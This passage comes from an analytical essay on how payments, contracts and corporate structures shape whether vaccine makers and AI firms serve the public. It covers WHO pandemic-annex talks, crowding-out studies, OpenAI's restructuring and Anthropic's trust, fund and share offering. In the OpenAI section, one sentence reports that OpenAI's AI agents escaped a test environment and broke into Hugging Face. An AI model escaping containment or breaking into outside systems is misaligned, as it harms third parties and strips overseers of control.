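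Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for vaccines. This could give companies a selfish reason to take part, because they need this material to develop their products. Countries have not yet agreed on the annex that would set out the details. Nobody can sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

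In May 2026 members gave themselves another year to finish the annex, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. African countries want to keep control of their samples and data, and want companies to accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union prefers to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts, but the EU fears that strict terms from the earliest stage of research would slow the work and drive companies to get pathogens elsewhere.

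Developing countries do not want to rely on promises again. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, quotes a Pakistani negotiator who rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" as a substitute for contracts. In *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Cullinan (2026) reports that Indonesia said at the talks in November that no country wanted its response to depend on charity. In 2016, Doctors Without Borders refused a million free doses of Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccine for a similar reason, arguing that a company can end a donation whenever it likes and use it to justify high prices elsewhere. A month later, Pfizer cut its price for humanitarian groups.

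The Brazilian diplomat who co-chairs the talks reported considerable progress on both access and benefits in the November round (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), but as of early December 2026 the agreement is not binding on any country.

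Even after the agreement takes effect, the body that oversees compliance will be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations, and the WHO will have no power to change national policies. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left the WHO in January 2026. A government in India's position could probably still keep doses at home and risk little more than damage to its reputation.

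### Can payment drive out goodwill?

Binding contracts and payments could still do harm if they crowd out goodwill. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They had six of the centres fine parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see the teachers' extra time as a cheap service they could buy. A fine of $50 might well have reduced late pickups.

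Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, had made a similar argument about blood in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). Britain relied on unpaid donors, while the United States bought much of its blood. Titmuss argued that payment discouraged giving and attracted donors with unsafe blood. But Britain and the United States differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of payment.

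Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested the idea in Sweden by offering some people about $7 to become blood donors. The offer cut the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%, but had no significant effect on men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared.

Larger studies of actual donations mostly found the opposite. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed 19 rewards that blood services had offered, such as gift cards and time off work, and found that 18 increased donations. In a randomised trial in Sweden, an offer of about $24 also raised Covid-19 vaccination uptake by roughly 4 percentage points. Florian Schneider and colleagues (2023) followed up and found no sign that the payment had made people less willing to get later doses or weakened their sense of civic duty.

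The economist Samuel Bowles (2008) reviewed many experiments in *Science* and concluded that incentives can backfire when they express distrust, make people feel controlled or suggest that selfishness is acceptable. Thanking a donor with a reward sends a different message from fining a parent as a cheat, so the way a payment is presented may matter as much as its size.

### Does crowding out apply to companies?

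When a company cares little about buyers, a payment has little goodwill to crowd out. In the pricing example, a seller who puts a weight of 0.1 on buyers' gains charges 57.9. If a payment destroyed this concern completely, the seller would charge 60 in any market the contract did not cover, but would still charge the agreed price in the market it did cover. Crowding out is a greater danger when the decision-maker cares a lot and the contract leaves much to their discretion.

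GSK and Pfizer showed no obvious loss of goodwill. They increased their supply of pneumococcal vaccine as Gavi asked for more, and later accepted lower prices. Oxford had more goodwill to lose, since it had initially offered to give its vaccine away. KFF Health News reports that the university held half of Vaccitech, a company that could profit from the vaccine after the pandemic, and that two of the university's leading vaccine scientists held 5.25% each. But the report does not show that these stakes influenced Oxford's choice of an exclusive licence.

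Executives can respond to distrust much as other people do. Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) had chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry play a trust game in which some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned too little money. Executives returned the least when the investor made the threat, and the most when the investor could have made it but chose not to. This suggests that a health ministry might do best to have a penalty available but not threaten to use it while negotiating. The effect is probably weaker when executives set a vaccine's price, because they also have to answer to shareholders and are less free to reward trust than they were in the game.

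## OpenAI: a nonprofit mission inside a growing company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, as a charity, so it had no shareholders to answer to. Its leaders have since loosened or replaced several of the commitments meant to make its technology benefit everyone, usually when they needed more money.

### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI's founders filed its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) that December in Delaware. They announced $1 billion in pledges and said they wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also planned to publish their work and share any patents. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the charity's legal purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI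 as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Donors eventually gave about $130 million, far less than they had pledged, while the cost of computing rose into the billions. OpenAI also dropped its plan to publish. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition as well as safety.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity and promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. Its most unusual promise is to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never invoked this clause, and it would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. The clause may soon become relevant, because Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system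 he would call AGI by the end of the year.

To raise money, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and later investors had lower caps. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary and kept the right to decide what to do with AGI. OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

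Early investors in risky companies expect most of them to fail, so a cap of 100 times the investment is less generous than it sounds. An investor who loses 49 out of 50 equal investments and gets back 100 times the last one only doubles their money overall. Investors with ordinary motives could therefore accept the cap, which would have limited their returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale.

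### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples in public. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had a financial reason to do so, in addition to loyalty, because they were about to sell some of their stakes in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

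One of the three, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misled it about safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or finances, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode is therefore weak evidence that investors overrode the mission on a specific issue.

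The episode is better evidence about the limits of a legal power. Bentham relied on dismissal to keep officials honest, and OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman. But dismissal worked badly without publicity, Bentham's other main device. Most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave, and the directors had not told them or the public enough to win support.

### The plan to drop nonprofit control

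In December 2024 OpenAI proposed moving control of its business from the nonprofit to a new public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares and spend its money on health care, education and science. Investors wanted a more conventional company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to provide up to $40 billion, an amount that would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

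The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It still intended to remove the profit caps. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that removing them would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required.

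OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares and kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market if that would serve humanity better.

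### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a profit-making company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not fix the weights. In the earlier pricing example, a board could put a weight of 0.1 on buyers' gains and charge 57.9, or a weight of 0.5 and charge 46.7. Either choice would probably be lawful, because directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgement would approve.

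Very few people can take the directors to court over this balance. The intended beneficiaries cannot, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the company, a stake worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's valuation in October 2025. If OpenAI were listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million would be enough, but most shareholders who dislike the balance will want more profit.

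The statute also requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. So this legal form protects directors who want to be generous but puts little pressure on the rest.

### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI accepted stricter conditions, and in return the attorneys general did not oppose the deal. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the mission or give up control of the company.

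These conditions protect fair distribution less than they protect safety and security. If OpenAI raised its prices for hospitals or declined to offer a product in poor countries, that would probably not count as a safety or security decision, so the directors could weigh the mission against profit as usual.

Enforcement also depends on the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are elected by voters in their own states. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Most of those beneficiaries can't vote in either state. The California agreement opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and it requires the Foundation to give notice before moving either headquarters elsewhere.

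### Who gets the next dollar

If investors had put $1 billion into OpenAI under the old rules, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, they could have received up to $100 billion. The next dollar of profit would then have gone entirely to the nonprofit. Under the new rules, investors' returns have no cap. If the company paid out a dollar in proportion to the stakes of October 2025, the Foundation would get 26 cents, Microsoft 27 cents, and employees and other investors 47 cents.

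But the Foundation now receives its share from the first dollar, so it gets more than before if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The table shows the nonprofit's total under each arrangement, excluding the small equity stake it had before 2025 and the warrant it has now.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's share now |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
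| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation gains from the change below about $135 billion and loses above that amount. When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested. Returns of 100 times were still a long way off, so the nonprofit exchanged a claim on uncertain future profits for shares that were already worth a lot.

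Whether this was a good exchange depends on how likely an enormous success is. If there is a 99% chance that total profits will be $50 billion and a 1% chance that they will be $10 trillion, the capped arrangement is worth $99 billion to the nonprofit on average, and the new one is worth about $39 billion. But under the capped arrangement, the nonprofit would have a 99% chance of receiving nothing.

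The rare case also matters more than its dollar value suggests. An AI company could earn trillions by replacing much of the world's paid work, which might leave many people much poorer. An extra dollar would then help them more than it does today, so the cap would have sent the most money to the nonprofit when people had the greatest need for it.

The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, restores some of what the nonprofit gave up. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get, so outsiders cannot compare the warrant with the nonprofit's old claim. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might be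 better for the public.

### The Foundation's control in practice

The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them at any time. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

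This would be strong protection if the Foundation were independent of the company. But every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, initially sat on the company's board as well. To replace the company's directors, the Foundation's board would have had to remove nearly all of its own members from the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

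The attorneys general required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. In its September compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet named one. Two directors who joined in July sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, had joined its board. His appointment would meet Delaware's condition if he stays off the company's board.

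There is now some evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases and caused others by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted.

Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but decided they did not need to stop the test. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had hired staff to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

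### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He argued that his early dealings with Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had created a charitable trust, and that the two men had breached it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He wanted the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion paid to a charitable trust.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult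 because the deadline issue was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

A deadline like this is a problem for anyone who wants to hold a charity to its founding purpose. OpenAI changed in stages. It created a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, took larger investments from Microsoft over the next few years, and issued uncapped shares in 2025. A donor who tolerates the early stages may be too late to object once the result is clear. The attorneys general were in a better position because they could bargain before the last stage.

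### The country's richest charity

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

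In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end holdings. The comparison is unfair because the Foundation received the shares only two months before the end of the year. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas such as disease research, jobs and protection against AI's risks. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

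That is only about 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but at that rate it would spend about $8.4 billion a year, roughly ten times the cost of generic lenacapavir for everyone who needs protection from HIV. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

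Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in shares, which it has to sell before it can make grants on that scale. Selling would be easier once OpenAI is listed on a stock exchange. The company had filed initial paperwork for a share offering by July 2026, and reports in September put the offering in 2027 or sooner. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board through its Class N shares. Bracy's coalition of nonprofits and unions has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses how this control could affect investors. California's attorney general has confirmed that an investigation of OpenAI is under way.

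The Foundation, like the seller who earned to give, has a charitable reason to want high profits. If it set the price in the pricing example, received 26% of the profit and valued a dollar of grants at 100 times a dollar of buyers' gains, it would charge 59.2. If it valued them equally, it would want a price below the cost of production. We can't tell from OpenAI's free version of ChatGPT how the Foundation would make this choice, because the free version also attracts paying customers.

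### Did the mission survive?

In the favourable account, OpenAI kept its mission and found the money to pursue it. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argues that the Foundation will have more to give away as the company grows. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the deal because it keeps a nonprofit in control and leaves the company able to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). A charity with $130 million in donations could not have built today's models. If OpenAI had refused outside investment, other companies would probably have built them anyway, without a nonprofit in control.

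Critics compare the result with what the nonprofit had before. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, likens the deal to a mugging in which the victim talks the mugger down to half the money. The scholar Ebrahim, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks changes in the mission statement put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI's recent tax filings no longer describe a mission to build AI "safely" and without a need for financial return. This is weak evidence by itself, because the legal mission in the nonprofit's certificate stayed the same through the restructuring.

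The critics are right that OpenAI gave up several safeguards when it needed capital. It moved from donations to investment with capped returns in 2019, and then to ordinary shares in 2025. But the nonprofit kept control of the board in 2025, against OpenAI's own proposal. It did so because two public officials had the power to block the deal and used it, after OpenAI's good intentions had not been enough to protect that control.

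The safeguards that survived best concern safety. Open publication, the cap and the nonprofit's authority over AGI dealt more directly with sharing the technology, and all three are gone. The Foundation still has a right under the California agreement to use OpenAI's models, research and staff without charge when it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two boards disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to supply AI tools to clinics in poor countries, for example, and the company would have to pay for it.

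## Anthropic: founders' pledges, a trust and shareholders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. It develops the Claude models and has always been a for-profit company, with no charity above it. It relies partly on the values of its founders, who have promised to give away most of their shares, to keep it serving the public. It also relies on a trust that elects most of its directors. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public in the largest such offering on record.

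### Who elects the board

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors profit. It became a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business today, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form does not give directors an incentive to serve the public. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees.

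The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
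| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the Trust fills the other four. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many shares Anthropic sells to others, so the founders decide who gets those three seats. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on ordinary matters.

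The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, their share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all of their directors at once.

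### What the Trust can and cannot do

Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones. Anthropic says they own none of its shares and are paid only for their time. This gives them an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth rises with OpenAI's profits. A trustee who thinks Anthropic should charge hospitals less, or delay a product, doesn't have to worry that lower profits would leave the trust with less money for grants.

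The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, one of the organisations working to get generic lenacapavir to poor countries. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty at the time of the offering.

Trustees who object to a company decision can advise against it and then replace directors who ignore the advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), published a few days before the prospectus, says that the Trust can stop company decisions, but the prospectus does not support this if it means a direct veto. The Trust's share has no vote on general shareholder matters, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that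 the prospectus expressly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

That power also has an effect only if the Trust uses it. In early October, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie. Zinner adds that one of the Trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement. If someone outside the Trust has to give that approval, the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

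In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls choosing five people as trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also found nothing explicit in the prospectus about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's agreement with California settles this by letting a committee of the nonprofit stop a release.

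### Who can overrule the Trust

Outside shareholders cannot overrule the Trust by themselves, because the founders can outvote them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. This may be right, since the cover page says employees can vote on limited matters, but it does not list those matters and so does not confirm the reading.

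The charter that loops examined in October gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. They could convert its special share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. From this, loops inferred that any means of removing the Trust without the trustees' consent must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

An override could guard against trustees who become lazy or eccentric, since they choose their own successors and nobody elects them. But an override held by founders and employees gives the final decision to people who own a lot of Anthropic shares. An employee whose savings are in those shares may find it hard to back a trustee who wants the company to earn less. OpenAI's staff had the same kind of financial interest in 2023, when they threatened to leave with Altman.

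Bentham would have objected most to the secrecy of the agreement that governs Anthropic's trustees. Under his Code, voters could see what an official had done and then dismiss him. Without access to the agreement, the public cannot tell how secure the trustees are when they disagree with the company.

### What the founders and staff have pledged

Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. A founder who keeps the promise would give away about $16 billion and still have $4 billion.

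Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts. About half of employees take part. The matching programme cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses, according to the prospectus as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

Anthropic says that all these promises and a new fund will together give roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. It has not published a breakdown, but the share counts allow a rough one. The founders' pledges come to about 8% of the company and the fund to 5%, which leaves about 7% for employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts.

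The founders' pledges transfer money but not control. Their voting share is separate from their other shares, so Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% of what they own and still hold the controlling vote.

Ericson's formula helps to show whether the pledge might also change how the founders run the company. A founder with 240 million shares owns about 1.3% of Anthropic. If this founder cares about other people's welfare at a rate of θ = 0.01, and gets nothing personally from lower prices, they want the company to put a weight of

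0.01/(0.013 + 0.01) ≈ 0.43

on customers' gains. After giving away 80% of the shares, the founder owns only 0.26%, and the weight rises to about 0.79. In the pricing example the preferred price would fall from about 49 to about 34, because the founder would have less to lose from a lower profit.

This assumes that the founder stops caring about the donated shares, but someone who has chosen a favourite charity will probably go on caring. If the founder thinks that a donated dollar does 100 times as much good as a dollar saved by a customer, donating a dollar is worth as much to them as keeping it (100 × 0.01 = 1). The weight then stays at 0.43 and the pledge does not affect prices. So the founders' generosity should eventually help whoever receives their donations, but we cannot tell from it whether Anthropic's customers will benefit.

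### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline.

The announcement left it unclear what happens if the company triples in value. A tripling is an increase of 200%. If every step is half of the original baseline, this makes four steps, and the Fund would receive

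5% + 4 × 2% = 13%.

If each step is instead 50% above the previous one, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline. A company that has tripled has passed only two of them, so the Fund would receive 5% + 2 × 2% = 9%.

The gap between the two readings grows quickly, and the prospectus shows that 9% is correct. As quoted by Token Runner, it allows the board to add shares each time the share price rises 50% above "the prior share price milestone", starting from the offering price.

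| Share price compared with the offering price | Fund's share if each step is half the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2.25 times | 9% | 9% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

These are maximums, because the board can decline to add anything. The true figures are also slightly lower, because the company would issue new shares to the Fund, increasing the total. After two full steps, the Fund would own about 8.7% of the company.

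The additions would slightly reduce other shareholders' stakes. Someone who bought $100 of shares at the offering would have $150 at the first step and would lose about $3 of it. Because investors pay only after a large gain, the promise should not deter many of them. OpenAI's old profit cap worked on the same principle but went much further, giving the nonprofit everything above the cap.

The Fund also grows when it may be needed most. Anthropic says it might help workers who lose out to AI, for example, and widespread job losses are more likely if AI companies have become enormously valuable.

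### What is still undecided

It is unclear whether shareholders ever voted on the Fund. The October announcement made the 5% "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, according to Token Runner, the prospectus reported that the company had already contributed 846,840,960 shares, and did not mention a vote.

The recipients are undecided too. Anthropic has suggested large donations to existing charities and direct payments to "specific populations". For a utilitarian who assumes logarithmic utility, a dollar does 20 times as much good for someone who lives on $1,000 a year as for a laid-off American who lives on $20,000. But a company worried about a political backlash at home would have reason to pay the American.

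Control of the Fund is the largest open question. So far, Anthropic has moved the shares into the Fund, a subsidiary it wholly owns, and no outsider has received them. Until the board approves a governance structure, it decides what the Fund pays out, and the Fund may give its shares away or sell them. The company says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. It has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, and to publish details of the Fund's governance "in the coming months".

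Anthropic seems to have given up some public oversight by not using a charity. Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI on the public's behalf in 2025 because they supervise charities. They would probably have much less power over the subsidiary of a business.

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the Fund but told the Associated Press that he would not get too excited before seeing "some evidence of what's actually happening". The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Both remarks appear in ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). Marcus is right that the company still has control. Whether it publishes the Fund's rules will help show if it is avoiding disclosure.

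### After the share offering

The offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, most of them suppliers of its chips and computing power, bought another $26 billion of shares, which carry no votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs.

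At $83 a share, the Fund's holding was worth about $70 billion. The new shares had already reduced its stake to about 4.6% of the company. If the Fund spent at the 5% annual rate of private foundations, it would pay out about $3.5 billion a year.

The first milestone is a share price of $124.50, and the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. The board cannot make its first addition until the price has closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, which means about April 2027 at the earliest.

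New shareholders cannot vote the founders out, but Anthropic also has obligations to its suppliers. It owes about $70.7 billion under contracts that fall due in the year after September 2026, and roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing. It would still owe this money if it decided that slowing down would be better for humanity. The contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, though Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

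### The competition problem

These arrangements apply to only one company. A company that gives up profit or speed for other people's sake may fall behind companies that do not, and reforming it would then change little.

Low prices do not always cause this problem. Suppose two firms sell the product in the pricing example, and each decides how much to make while taking the other's output as given. If both are selfish, the price is 46.7 and each earns a profit of 711. If one puts a weight of 0.5 on buyers' gains, it makes 48 units, its selfish rival cuts back to 16, and the price falls to 36. The generous firm gains customers and earns 768, while its rival earns 256. But a firm with w = 1 would charge 20, earn nothing, and be unable to pay for its next product.

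Stopping or slowing down is different, because rivals can take over a firm's customers. Suppose five firms each make 13.3 units, and one stops because it decides that the product is dangerous. The other four then raise their output to 16 units each, replacing 10.7 of the 13.3 units lost. Total output falls by only 4%, and the industry loses its most cautious firm.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In its earlier safety policy, it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In the revised policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic takes a similar position in the prospectus. It will let outside evaluators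 work inside the company, but it will slow the development of advanced AI only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and can easily replace what the cautious firm withholds. A leader with a six-month advantage can pause for several months before anyone overtakes it. Rivals may also learn from the leader's products, so its pause might slow them too. If all five firms in the example reason that stopping alone is pointless, none stops, although they might all prefer an industry-wide halt.

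Better motives do not necessarily solve this. Suppose two AI companies care only about the world's welfare, but each trusts itself more than the other. Each values the future at 100 if it leads and at 60 if its rival does. Racing makes the technology more dangerous, which lowers that value by 5 for each company that races. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of leading.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
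|---|---|---|
| This company holds back | 80 | 55 |
| This company races | 95 | 70 |

Each number is how good the result looks to one company, and its rival faces the same choice. Racing looks better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 70, when both could have had 80. They could avoid this if each trusted the other's judgement, or if someone could bind them both and check that they complied. The example is another problem for the sufficiency claim, because every decision-maker in it cares about everyone and the result is still worse than it could have been.

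### The case against Anthropic and its defence

Mowshowitz criticises the prospectus for playing down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus mentions the risk to humanity's survival only briefly, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Investors who bought shares on that description may object more strongly if safety later costs them money. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", so it may be better at catching mismanagement than at recognising a dangerous model.

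Scholars who spoke to the Associated Press worried about how much the company can decide for itself. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' restrictions as they lose customers to less restricted Chinese models. She also thought people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity. Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, so a company with that belief could easily conclude that it was keeping its promise.

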